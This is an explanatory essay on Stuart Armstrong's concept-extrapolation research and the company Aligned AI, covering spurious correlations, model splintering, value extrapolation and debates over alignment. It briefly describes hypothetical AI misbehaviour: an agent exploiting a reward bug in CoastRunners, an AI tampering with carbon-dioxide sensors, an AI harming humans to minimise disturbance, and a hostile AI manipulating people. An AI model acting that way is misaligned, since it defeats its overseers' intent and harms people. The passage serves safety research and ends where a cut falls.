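# Concept extrapolation and Aligned AI: a research programme and the company founded on it

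## The problem: training examples do not settle what a concept means

Concept extrapolation is a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It comes from Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training and a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. An AI system learns a concept from a limited set of examples and then has to apply it in situations the examples didn't cover. Armstrong wants the system to work out the different ways the concept could extend to the new situation, and then to act cautiously or ask a human which one they meant. When the concept is a goal or a human value, this is usually called value extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer, treats value extrapolation as one case of the general idea. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, to develop the idea.

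### Lions and huskies

The programme's early test case was training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell lions from huskies. The classifier learns from labelled data, in this case photographs paired with the right answers, and training adjusts it until its answers match the labels. Suppose every lion in the photographs stands in desert and every husky stands in snow. Thomas and Eli point out in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that this leaves the task under-defined, because a program that sorts by the animal and one that sorts by the background would both get every training picture right.

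If the program is then shown a lion in snow, the animal rule gives "lion" and the background rule gives "husky". The training pictures don't favour either rule, because the two rules agree on all of them, and ten thousand more pictures of lions in the desert would not help. Most people find "lion" obvious because they know that people who collect photographs of lions and huskies tend to care about animals, but the pictures don't contain that information. To the program the labels are two arbitrary marks, and a surveyor sorting the pictures by terrain could have produced the same two groups.

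Classifiers can learn to rely on backgrounds. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) deliberately trained one to do so, using 20 images hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers added explanations of the individual predictions, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the researchers chose the training images to produce this effect, the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. It does suggest that people can see a classifier's mistakes and still miss the cause.

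A lion in snow is out of distribution for the program above, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, which means that it predicts the label but isn't what the trainers had in mind. Much of the research on spurious correlations deals with incomplete ones, where a few of the labelled lions stand in snow and the trainers can give those exceptions extra weight. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) study the harder case of complete spurious correlation, where the labelled data contain no exceptions.

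Their definition uses two concepts, say C₁ for the animal and C₂ for the background. The correlation between them is exactly 1 on the source distribution, the range of situations from which the labelled examples come, but below 1 on the target distribution, where the program will have to work. Both concepts fit the labelled examples equally well, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the program has learned the right one.

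The learner may have unlabelled data, meaning examples without the right answers. Unsorted photographs that included some lions in snow and some huskies on sand would show that animal and background do not always go together, but not which of them the trainers wanted the learner to identify. To settle that, someone has to supply at least a little more information, such as the correct label for one photograph of a lion in snow.

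Counting only two candidate rules is already a human simplification. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong described an even simpler task. Each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, and is labelled "zero" if both are zeros or "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would sort the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Which features matter depends on the unlabelled pictures that come later. If one shows a zero above a one, the useful division is between the top and bottom digits, but digits whose left and right halves don't match would require a different division.

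### From pictures to goals

The same gap appears in reinforcement learning, where a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a score for the results. A reward function assigns the score, and training teaches the agent to maximise it. Designers often write this function by hand, and they get it wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

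Goal misgeneralisation is a subtler failure, since it can occur even when the reward function is sound. The agent learns to do something that earns the reward in training. In a new setting it is just as skilful, but it pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes an example with a simulated mouse that learns to run mazes. If the mouse later runs expertly past a line to reach a gem, it has failed if its trainers meant it to collect lines, but succeeded if they meant gems. It is equally skilled in either case. An agent that became confused in the new maze would have achieved less, and its failure would have been easier to notice.

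### Why watching people is not enough

Writing down a reward function is error-prone, so an obvious alternative is value learning, in which the AI infers what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, one established method, the AI observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This method usually assumes that the person acts optimally, apart from some random error. But real people make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer both what the person wants and what mistakes they make in pursuing it.

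Armstrong's work with Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they pursue it. A man who loses at chess every week may want to win and play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into conduct, biases included. The person's policy π, which is what they do in every situation, is then p(R) = π. Even an AI that knew π perfectly, and so could predict everything the person does, could not work out R from it, because any reward function is compatible with π if the planner ignores R and always outputs π.

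Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). In one of the simplest pairs, the person wants nothing and merely carries out π. In another, the person wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform, which makes everyone perfectly rational. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the mirror image takes hardly any more code to describe. The argument needs a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, for qualitative reasons, that a sensible account of a human being must be long and complicated, but the mirror image is a problem even if they are wrong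 about that.

None of this matters for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories of physics that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But an AI meant to help the chess player has to know whether to help him win. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it needs "normative assumptions", which are starting beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can provide them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and often agree.

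This problem is harder than the one with the huskies, because no further observation of the chess player can decide between the two explanations of his behaviour. With the huskies, one correctly labelled lion in snow is enough to show whether the label refers to the animal or the background. Asking the chess player does not entirely solve the problem, because his answer is more behaviour, which an AI can use only if it already assumes that he understands the question and answers honestly. Any scheme in which an AI consults a human needs an assumption of this sort, including Armstrong's later proposal.

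He next tried to find the right assumptions through a research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. He explained the agenda in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His central assumption was that preferences are contained in people's mental models. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures the film with and without the friend there, and judges one better. Armstrong called this a partial preference, because the mental model leaves out nearly all of the world. The AI would first identify many partial preferences and then combine them. By default, it would add up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, and blend preferences about one's own identity more gently, because they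 are more fragile. The person's views about their own preferences could override these defaults.

Armstrong aimed for an adequate result and said that no single correct procedure existed, since human preferences are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and under-defined. The under-definition leads most directly to the later programme. A person's preference about a cinema trip does not determine what they would want in circumstances they have never imagined, so someone or something has to extend it. Similarly, an image of a lion in the desert does not determine the label for a lion in the snow. Armstrong later said that value extrapolation included almost all of his earlier ideas.

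### The comparison with coherent extrapolated volition

The name "concept extrapolation" resembles that of an older idea, coherent extrapolated volition, which is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Roughly, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control, and act on that. When Armstrong announced the company, one reader objected that extrapolating human values was practically the definition of Yudkowsky's idea and asked what progress there had been in the decade since. Another looked through Yudkowsky's paper and concluded that the two ideas were basically the same.

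Armstrong replied that the two proposals extrapolate different things. Yudkowsky's extrapolates the person, and the values follow once the idealised person is defined. Armstrong's extends features and concepts from one model of the world to another. He said this can begin without any knowledge of human psychology, and at first without even knowing that humans exist. The lion and husky problem supports this, since a program can discover that animal and background are separate features while knowing nothing about the people who took the photographs.

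He had also objected earlier that the process of idealising people might go wrong and settle on something bad, though he thought Yudkowsky's more recent version was less vulnerable to this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he had already said he was wary of any method that stops only when a set of values meets its own standards, because it could end up arbitrarily far from the person's actual preferences. He wanted the result to stay close to them.

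The two proposals start in different places, but they become more similar when the concept is human welfare, because extending it requires knowledge of people and someone has to choose among the candidate extensions. On AXRP, Armstrong listed possible ways to choose, including idealising human feedback in ways that humans themselves would endorse. That is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, so the readers who saw a resemblance had a point.

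## Model splintering and concept extrapolation: the proposal

For a long time a stopped heart was a good definition of death, because anyone whose heart had stopped was also permanently unresponsive and their brain soon began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart, replace it and wake the patient up. *Concept Extrapolation* describes a hypothetical police AI that uses only the old definition and so arrests transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and they would have to revise the definition again if anyone learned to rebuild a brain.

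Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. In 2020 he described it as a problem behind many others in AI safety. A plan looks safe in a simplified model of the world, but its meaning becomes unclear in a more general one. For example, an AI chief executive told to make money might act much like a human one while laws and rivals constrain it. Without those constraints, it could turn everything within reach into a money-making process that produces nothing of value.

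The problem affects most words. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, labels such as "happiness" and "human being" stand for groups of features that usually occur together, and a label no longer fits when its features stop doing so. *Concept Extrapolation* exempts only concepts with a mathematical definition. It uses four terms, two for the problem and the response to it in general, and two for the problem and the response when they concern goals.

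| | Any concept | A value, goal or reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Model splintering: the world or the world-model changes so much that earlier concepts no longer clearly apply | Value splintering: a goal loses its clear meaning because the concepts behind it have splintered |
| Response | Concept extrapolation: extending a concept safely from a narrow setting to a wider one | Value extrapolation: doing the same for a value, goal or reward function |

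The primer's example of value splintering is an AI whose task is to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. Normally the readings reflect the actual level of the gas. If the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, "low readings" and "little carbon dioxide" become different goals. A gain in the AI's abilities is enough to separate them, even if the atmosphere hasn't changed.

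Human values splinter too. In the slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. One country could satisfy all of this person's strong preferences. When Yugoslavia broke up, the preferences conflicted, and nothing in them determined which should take priority.

Many theoretical approaches to AI start from an ideal, such as a reasoner that considers every possible computer program, and then look for practical approximations. Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next instead. One reason was that nobody has a complete moral theory to approximate, though people can often recognise an improvement. Another was that the ideal reasoner would handle the change from classical to quantum physics as it handles every observation, by shifting probability from some programs to others.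 An AI that is supposed to stop and check its goals at such changes needs a way to recognise them.

### Features, environments and probabilities

*Model splintering formalism*, a technical companion to the 2020 proposal, describes a model M as three things: M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features the model can describe. Each feature has a name and a set of possible values. For example, "temperature" might take any positive number. A world specifies which values each feature has. A feature can have several values or none, such as white light having many frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments, meaning the worlds in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, E would leave out extreme speeds and very strong gravity. Q is a probability distribution over E, which the model uses to make predictions. If E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments, Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability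 that the world is in E₁, given that it is in E₂. A gas model can use this to predict temperature from pressure and volume.

Armstrong compares M with a newer model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, using a map q from new environments to the old ones they correspond to. Often q drops details that the old model lacked. Every old environment needs at least one new counterpart, but some new environments may match nothing in the old model, so q is defined on a subset of E*, written E*₀. M* is a refinement of M if its predictions, translated back through q, are at least as good as the old ones. "Good" means some mixture of accuracy and simplicity, but the formalism doesn't specify the mixture.

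Let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model for which R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀. R* must therefore give the old score wherever the old model applied, but it can give any score elsewhere.

The new model splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or has several that disagree. Without the word "natural", almost any change would count as splintering, because someone could write a rule that followed the old one until this morning and reversed it afterwards. Armstrong therefore requires a natural refactoring to have a simple definition and match the old scores at least approximately. He acknowledges that "simple" and "approximately" are loose terms. A programmer would have to make both precise before an AI could use the definition to detect splintering.

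One reader objected that Armstrong was conflating two kinds of event. In one, a system meets something outside its training distribution but its set of features stays the same, as when a classifier that learned from black cats and white dogs meets a white cat. In the other, the surroundings stay the same and the system revises its own model. The reader thought the difference mattered for prevention, since engineers might control the surroundings in one case and the learning process in the other. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent itself could do once it suspected a problem, and the reader agreed that the remedies might then be much the same.

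### A gas with sixteen states

On AXRP, Armstrong described a toy version of the formalism. Someone lists the features of two models, translates between them, and checks whether their probability distributions match. As an example, he compared the ideal gas law, which links pressure, volume and temperature, with a model of bouncing atoms. If all the atoms are of one type, the gas law can still hold as a statistical summary of their motion. If there are several types, the comparison may show that the law was slightly wrong.

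*Generalised models*, a more mathematical treatment, includes a gas example small enough to work through by hand. Pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the constants are chosen so that temperature T equals PV. If P is 2 and V is 3, then T must be 6. There are sixteen possible states, each with probability 1/16.

Suppose physicists discover that the gas comes in two equally common types, light and heavy. The new model adds this as a feature and has 32 states, each with probability 1/32. The map q drops the type. If both types obey T = PV, each old state corresponds to two new ones whose probabilities add up to the original 1/16, so the new model still makes every prediction the old one did.

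Now suppose that heavy gas breaks the law in one state, with a temperature of 5 when P is 4 and V is 1. If we ignore the type of gas, the new model gives a probability of 1/32 to the state with that pressure and volume and a temperature of 4, where the old model gave 1/16. It also gives 1/32 to the state with the same pressure and volume and a temperature of 5, which the old model ruled out. *Generalised models* measures the mismatch by the smallest total change in probabilities, across both models, that would make them fit together perfectly. Here that is |1/16 − 1/32| + |0 − 1/32| = 1/16, on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means that the two models could be different views of the same reality.

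Even this small mismatch can splinter a goal. Suppose an agent's reward function, written for the old model, rewards it for keeping the temperature at 4. In that model, T = 4 and PV = 4 were equivalent, so the designers could have used either. The two conditions now differ for heavy gas at P = 4 and V = 1, where PV is 4 but the temperature is 5. A goal of keeping the volume at 3 would be unaffected. The distance between two models is therefore not a measure of how badly a particular goal has splintered.

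In physics, a good extension preserves the results that the old theory got right. Relativity and Newtonian mechanics nearly agree at everyday speeds, so a relativistic concept of mass should give nearly the old answers there. On AXRP, Armstrong said there was little choice in how to extend mass and energy to relativity. But in 2020 he had named total rest mass as a feature that special relativity splinters. For example, heating a sealed box of gas leaves the rest masses of the molecules unchanged but makes the box as a whole very slightly more massive. The molecules' total rest mass and the mass of the whole box are both close to what Newton meant by mass. Physicists can use both concepts, but an agent with a goal about mass would have to know which one its designers wanted.

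Armstrong also tried to express the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. The models are the objects, and the permitted ways of moving between models are the arrows. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, written by a category theorist, found that Armstrong had not settled what should count as an arrow. He had listed several possible conditions, but even ordinary learning from evidence failed them, because the worlds it rules out have no counterpart in the updated model. It meets one of the conditions only when the arrow is reversed. The category theorist hoped for theorems about when a way of updating a model is safe, but saw little prospect of them until someone chose the right arrows.

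Armstrong was hardly more confident. *Generalised models as a category* already expressed doubts about category theory as a tool, and his slides list features and improvements to Q as poorly integrated. On AXRP he said the formalism had reassured him that any change of world-model could be written in one language. He didn't know whether the formalism was useful for anything beyond thinking, and expected to find out from experiments.

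### The red egg

Armstrong's slides also use an example from Yudkowsky about two kinds of object, rubes and bleggs. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. Then someone finds a red, furred egg that contains vanadium and does not glow.

Suppose an AI has learned to count rubes by four visible features: red, smooth, cube-shaped and dark. Each feature scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. On ordinary objects, any weighted sum of the four gives the right count if the weights add up to 1. Four such rules give four different scores for the new egg.

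| Rule | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Red, dark, furred egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | −½ |

The last rule, which Armstrong used in 2020, counts redness as evidence against being a rube. Testing it on ordinary rubes and bleggs would not reveal this, because the other three features always outweigh colour.

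All four rules preserve the old verdicts, so a good extension must also preserve the reason for sorting the objects. The egg belongs with the bleggs if a factory is sorting objects to extract vanadium, and with the rubes if it is sorting them for red ornaments. Physicists could test whether the old law held by measuring the heavy gas, but measuring the egg won't reveal why the factory is sorting the objects.

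Some of what people care about never varies in the training data. An AI that learned from happy and sad humans might replace them all with cheerful robots, because the happy and sad examples all had human brains. Armstrong suggested adding a reward for familiar conditions, for example R_M(e) = log Q(e), where Q(e) is the probability of an environment e under the distribution from training. This reward falls as e becomes less likely, so a world full of robots would score very badly.

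He thought the rule was almost certainly too restrictive. If time is one of the features, everything after training is unfamiliar. He suggested adding more examples or stating which features may vary. A medical AI, for instance, could treat digestion and brain activity as separable and concentrate on protecting the brain. But someone has to know that the brain matters more, so the designers still supply part of the answer. *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* gives a more general standard, which is that an AI that has to depart from a person's simple model of what it should do should depart with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible.

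### Noticing, generating and acting

The procedure begins when the AI detects that a concept has splintered. It looks for natural extensions of its reward function that agree in the training environment but disagree in the wider one. New features alone do not mean that a concept has splintered. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple but are still smooth, dark cubes, the old categories still work.

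Armstrong also wanted the AI to compare each new model with the original training environment, not just with its latest version of the goal. Suppose every red object in training was a cube, but the AI noticed only colour. It may leave training with the goal "count red objects" and learn about shape later. If it then checks a red egg only against that goal, it will find no problem. It has to look back at the training data to see that the egg is ambiguous, since the trainers might have meant cubes.

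Next the AI generates the possible extensions. Armstrong said on AXRP that getting the right extension onto the list was one of the bigger challenges, and that choosing from the list mattered less at this stage. His example was an AI trained on videos of happy people. "Make videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly. "Make people happy" fits a little less well, but Armstrong expected an AI with a good model of the world to find it easily, because it explains the videos far more naturally than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He called this a strong belief and said he had not proved it. Aligned AI later tested the generating stage on images, using its HappyFaces benchmark and ACE algorithm.

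Once the AI has a list of extensions, it can act conservatively by choosing actions that do reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong proposed that the AI become more cautious the more its reward function splinters. He thought earlier cautious designs lacked a good guide to how cautious to be.

One way of combining extensions is to add the logarithms of their scores. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between happy people and videos of happy people, and each goal scores one point per unit. Adding the scores gives 100 for every split, so the AI has no reason to prefer one. Adding the logarithms ranks the splits in the same order as multiplying the scores. A 50–50 split gives a product of 2,500 and a 99–1 split gives 99, so the AI divides its resources equally. This would produce many happy people but use half of the resources on videos. With ten such goals on the list and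 only one worth having, the AI would waste nine-tenths of its resources. The method therefore depends on keeping bad extensions off the list.

The conservative mixture also fails when two extensions are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The same evidence fits the goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. From then on, the two goals are directly opposed. Armstrong agreed that strictly opposed values were very hard to combine, and described the mixture as a placeholder for a fuller method.

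He argued that the AI should ignore such reversals unless it had evidence for them, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow. Filan asked how a program would do this. Armstrong answered that odd extensions tend to cancel out, since for every one in which a value drops to zero there is another in which it doubles, and the average of the two is the original value. But this works only if the extensions are spread evenly around the original value. If they are spread evenly around zero, the AI ends up indifferent. Armstrong's reasons for favouring the original value were simplicity and people's own views about how their preferences should behave. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, the philosophical question of why past experience should be any guide to the future. The two problems differ in an important way, because a bad scientific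 guess eventually leads to a wrong prediction, while an AI that has extended a value badly may see nothing go wrong.

The alternative to a mixture is to ask a human. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Armstrong wanted the AI to ask only when its reward function splinters and the answer would make a difference. *Concept Extrapolation* cites a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Under Armstrong's scheme, the program would produce one detector for collapsed lungs and another for chest drains, then ask its programmers which one they wanted.

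An answer of this kind can rule out more possibilities than a label for a single image can. Rubes and bleggs differ in five features: colour, texture, shape, glow and metal. If each has two possible values, there are 32 kinds of object, and only two appear in training. Suppose the AI has five candidate rules, one for each feature. If it learns that the red, dark, furred egg with vanadium is a blegg, it can reject colour and glow, but it may need two more labels to decide between texture, shape and metal. The answer "we want to sort by metal" selects one rule and so settles how to classify all 30 unseen kinds.

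The advantage comes from having a short list of meaningful candidates. If there are only two candidates, such as the animal and the background in the husky pictures, a label for one well-chosen image is as useful as a direct answer. Without a list, there are about a billion ways to sort the 30 unseen kinds into rubes and bleggs, and one label eliminates only half of them. The person and the AI must also mean the same thing by "metal". A picture classifier can at least show someone the pictures, but one reader, who otherwise admired the proposal, didn't see how an advanced AI would explain a conflict between two of its very complicated concepts.

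On AXRP, Armstrong described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes an AI that consults people at first and continues alone when they can no longer guide it. It would rely on their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, which might include consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and similarity to their other values. Where these give no clear answer, the AI would take a conservative mixture and accept that it has nothing more to learn.

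### When several extensions are equally good

Armstrong does not think that every concept has a single correct extension. Physics can make it seem so, he said on AXRP, because its underlying laws turned out to be surprisingly simple, and because people may have forgotten the alternatives that earlier scientists rejected. "Temperature" has at least two modern descendants, including a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements have no clear descendants, although Filan pointed out that people still use the word "air" and mostly agree about what it covers.

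Moral concepts leave more room for choice. People's feelings about fairness are strong, but they depend on the situation and often conflict. Legal equality organises some of these feelings into a workable principle and leaves others out. Armstrong thought people who started again from the same feelings might arrive at a different principle. Human rights have been easier to extend, partly because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear in practice. It would be less clear if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. Some of the fiercest disputes today are about embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is already uncertain.

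As in his earlier research agenda, Armstrong does not expect a single correct extension and would accept any that people could live with, though no theory guarantees success. Most people have never decided how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and they might accept any of several answers. Hardly any of those answers lead to a world without art or people. Because more of any one thing usually brings diminishing benefits, many different compromises could produce a good world.

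The AI could also avoid situations in which the question arises. In 2020 Armstrong suggested that it should keep the world within conditions where its goals still have a clear meaning, and pursue them there. If nobody is engineered to want slavery, for example, there is no need for a theory of how to treat such people. This approach is most useful where people don't know what they would want, because asking more questions can reveal preferences they haven't expressed, but not ones they haven't formed yet.

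Avoiding ambiguity has a drawback, which one of Armstrong's own examples illustrates. He regards the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral idea, even though it went far beyond what the phrase was intended to mean in 1776. An AI built then to keep society within its familiar categories might have prevented this extension. People today call it a success partly because they hold the values it produced.

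## The claim that value extrapolation nearly solves alignment

Alignment means getting an AI to act in line with what people want. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from March 2022, Armstrong repeated the company's claim that value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. This would mean that every route to a safe and powerful AI has to solve value extrapolation, and that little else remains once someone has solved it.

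### Two strawberries on a plate

Some researchers hope to solve alignment in two stages, first learning how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely, and then pointing it at human values. Yudkowsky's test for the first stage is to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without killing everyone on Earth. An AI that passed would be very powerful, and it would have done what its operators meant, without twisting the definition of "strawberry", while leaving the rest of the world alone. The operators could then set it a larger task, such as working out what a group of moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

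Armstrong accepted that an AI that passed the test would probably be aligned, unless it was pretending or its operators had shut it in a box. But he didn't think anyone could build one without dealing with human values first. A powerful AI outside a box can't avoid affecting the world. It may order supplies, people will react to the news that it exists, and even trivial actions have chaotic consequences. Its operators can only ask that the effects not be large or dangerous, and neither word has a definition in physics.

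Suppose the AI's work unbalances the Earth very slightly, and it calculates that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years. Killing every human would displace very little mass by comparison, so an AI that wanted to minimise physical disturbance might kill everyone to correct the orbits. People are indifferent to some enormous changes and care intensely about some small ones, such as who owns what. If the AI used swarms of tiny robots to copy the strawberry, it would also have to decide who, if anyone, could use them afterwards. Some possible outcomes would be unlike anything in its training examples, so the AI would need value extrapolation to estimate their value, if only to avoid them.

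One reader denied that people are indifferent to the weather, arguing that they leave it to luck because they can't control it and would care a great deal if they could steer a hurricane away from a city. Armstrong replied that they would still be mostly indifferent to the same weather arriving six days later. The objection helps his case. Nobody blames a person whose electric fan contributes to a distant hurricane, but an AI that could foresee the hurricane would have to decide whether to run the fan.

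### How much of human values does an AI need?

Another reader accepted the argument but thought its conclusion was weak. The reader said that a safe AI will of course contain some information about human values, since even the language model GPT-3 contained a great deal. But that doesn't mean designers must build in all of them, including the answers to exotic philosophical cases. The AI could instead behave like a conscientious personal assistant.

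Armstrong offered a hard case in which an AI knows its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design will lead the world into an unprecedented situation. The reader answered that a good assistant would explain both options truthfully and ask. If the person's answer depended on the order of the questions, the assistant could ask how they wanted to be asked. If that failed too, it could choose at random.

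A third participant imagined an AI that makes its owner a cup of tea and avoids anything people would find even borderline unacceptable. Armstrong agreed that a very powerful AI could carry out such a task without destroying the world. But to tell acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones, it would need to know so much about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned.

The participant answered by comparing two instructions that someone called Alice might give her assistant. She could ask it to help as much as possible without doing anything she would regard as catastrophic, and add that doing nothing is always acceptable. Or she could ask it to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. The cautious instruction seems feasible, but a mistake in the utility function could be disastrous.

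The participant also thought the cautious assistant would take much less work to build. An AI could form the concept of "things people widely regard as uncontroversial" by watching a lot of videos, and its designers would only have to make it care about that one concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but no extra work on the AI's motives.

This reply separates learning what people value from being motivated by it, which Armstrong had conflated. The AI still has to do some extrapolation, because it has to recognise when a new action is unlike anything in the videos. The participant said that much of this cautious design came from reading Armstrong on model splintering. Someone else pointed out that the design also has a weakness, because an AI that searches for plans satisfying a list of written rules will tend to find ones that break the unwritten rules.

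*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a more general case against the necessity of value extrapolation, arguing that an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours, provided they together produce safe behaviour on any dangerous input the AI meets. It concedes that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI finding the nearest harmful plan that its scruples permit. The dangerous inputs will include unfamiliar ones, so the AI's scruples still have to carry over to new situations. But an AI that reliably stops and asks could manage with much less than a full extension of human values. Armstrong's argument better supports the need for some extrapolation than the need for full extrapolation.

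### Low impact, obedience and other partial methods

Armstrong's second argument that value extrapolation is necessary came from the record of other safety proposals. Researchers have tried to design AIs with little impact on the world, AIs with little power, and "Oracles", which only answer questions. In each case, they can easily give examples of what they want and don't want. They can then write a definition that sorts the examples correctly, but it fails in more general situations. One such definition uses attainable utility, which measures how well an agent could achieve various goals if it tried. An agent that keeps this measure steady will usually gain little power and cause few side effects. Armstrong thought this no longer held outside typical situations, so an agent could satisfy the definition without being safe.

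Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, fits the same pattern. On AXRP, Armstrong described it as an extrapolation of the concept of a well-intentioned assistant. People know what a well-intentioned human assistant is like, and they want to extend that concept to something far more intelligent. He distinguished this from many actual designs for corrigibility, which replace an AI's goal with another and can make it behave inconsistently. He wanted changes to an AI's goal to look, in retrospect, as if the AI had been learning about a single goal all along.

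The company claimed that if these methods fail because nobody can extend their central concept, then a way of extending concepts should make them work. In the question-and-answer session, Armstrong made the milder claim that value extrapolation makes most other approaches easier, and that many of them make value extrapolation easier in return. He expected that solving 10% of AI safety his way would bring more than 10% of the progress. But if the other methods also make value extrapolation easier, researchers could start with one of them instead. Methods that fail in the same way also may not share a solution, since the right way to extend "low impact" might have little to do with the right way to extend "helpful assistant".

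The partial methods also mattered to Armstrong because they offered a way around disagreements between people. One critic pointed out that several mathematical results show how hard it is to combine many people's preferences. For example, suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

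Armstrong replied that the problem is much easier in practice. One can put everyone's preferences on some reasonable scale, add them up and choose the option with the highest total. This breaks the circle because it uses the strength of each preference, but somebody has to choose the scale, and people who lose out may not find it reasonable. He also said that a low-impact AI could use value extrapolation without combining anyone's values. The critic doubted that this avoided the problem, because a single person's values may conflict in similar ways once an AI has extended them.

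Armstrong's own strawberry argument creates a further problem for this reply. If "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, building a low-impact AI requires deciding whose values count when people disagree about what matters. Nearly everyone would object to the death of humanity, so agreement on the worst outcomes may be enough for a very limited AI. That agreement would not settle whether an AI may prevent the invention of a new technology, which Armstrong listed among the impacts people care about. When someone else asked whose extrapolation the company would use, he said it aimed first for a result acceptable to one person and would generalise from there.

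### Why "almost sufficient"?

The argument for sufficiency is that people can never define their values completely, but an AI that extrapolates well can draw the right conclusions from an incomplete definition. Armstrong thought that this skill and some basic information about human values would be enough to align even a very powerful AI. On AXRP, he said that the better extrapolation worked, the less data people would have to supply. If it worked fantastically, which he didn't expect, they could get good outcomes by pointing vaguely at good things in the world.

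The target is also easier to meet than it might be, because Armstrong would accept any reasonable extension of people's values. He knew of no proof that this must fail.

Armstrong's announcement of the company cited humans as evidence, since they have shown some skill at extending their values. A reader replied that humans do so among dozens of others with similar abilities, where they benefit from cooperating and sharing values. People who go badly wrong also tend to lose power before they can do terrible things with it. Nobody knows how well humans extrapolate without those constraints. Armstrong said he put little weight on the comparison except as something to investigate, and wondered whether designers could reproduce the social conditions if they turned out to matter. That would be hardest for an AI much more powerful than anyone around it, because it would have no equals to restrain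 it.

*Value generalisation 2* suggests that researchers would also have to find out how people recognise unfamiliar situations. It cites Klein's work on human expertise to argue that people don't do this by reasoning in words. Transcripts of careful moral reasoning would help an AI weigh up the relevant concepts and reach a verdict, but the AI would have to learn to notice the unfamiliar features in some other way.

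An AI that knew someone's values perfectly might still fail to protect them from manipulation. Suppose a friend sends you a new moral argument, and your AI suspects that a hostile AI wrote it to manipulate you. Your AI may know exactly what you value now and still not know whether to show you the message. The reader who had favoured a conscientious assistant thought such problems were real but, on a very rough estimate, about 100 times less urgent than making AIs try to help in the first place. This reader conceded that a full understanding of values could help against threats. For example, someone who is unsure whether simulated suffering outweighs everything else is easier to blackmail with threats of it than someone who knows that it doesn't.

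### Too many concepts

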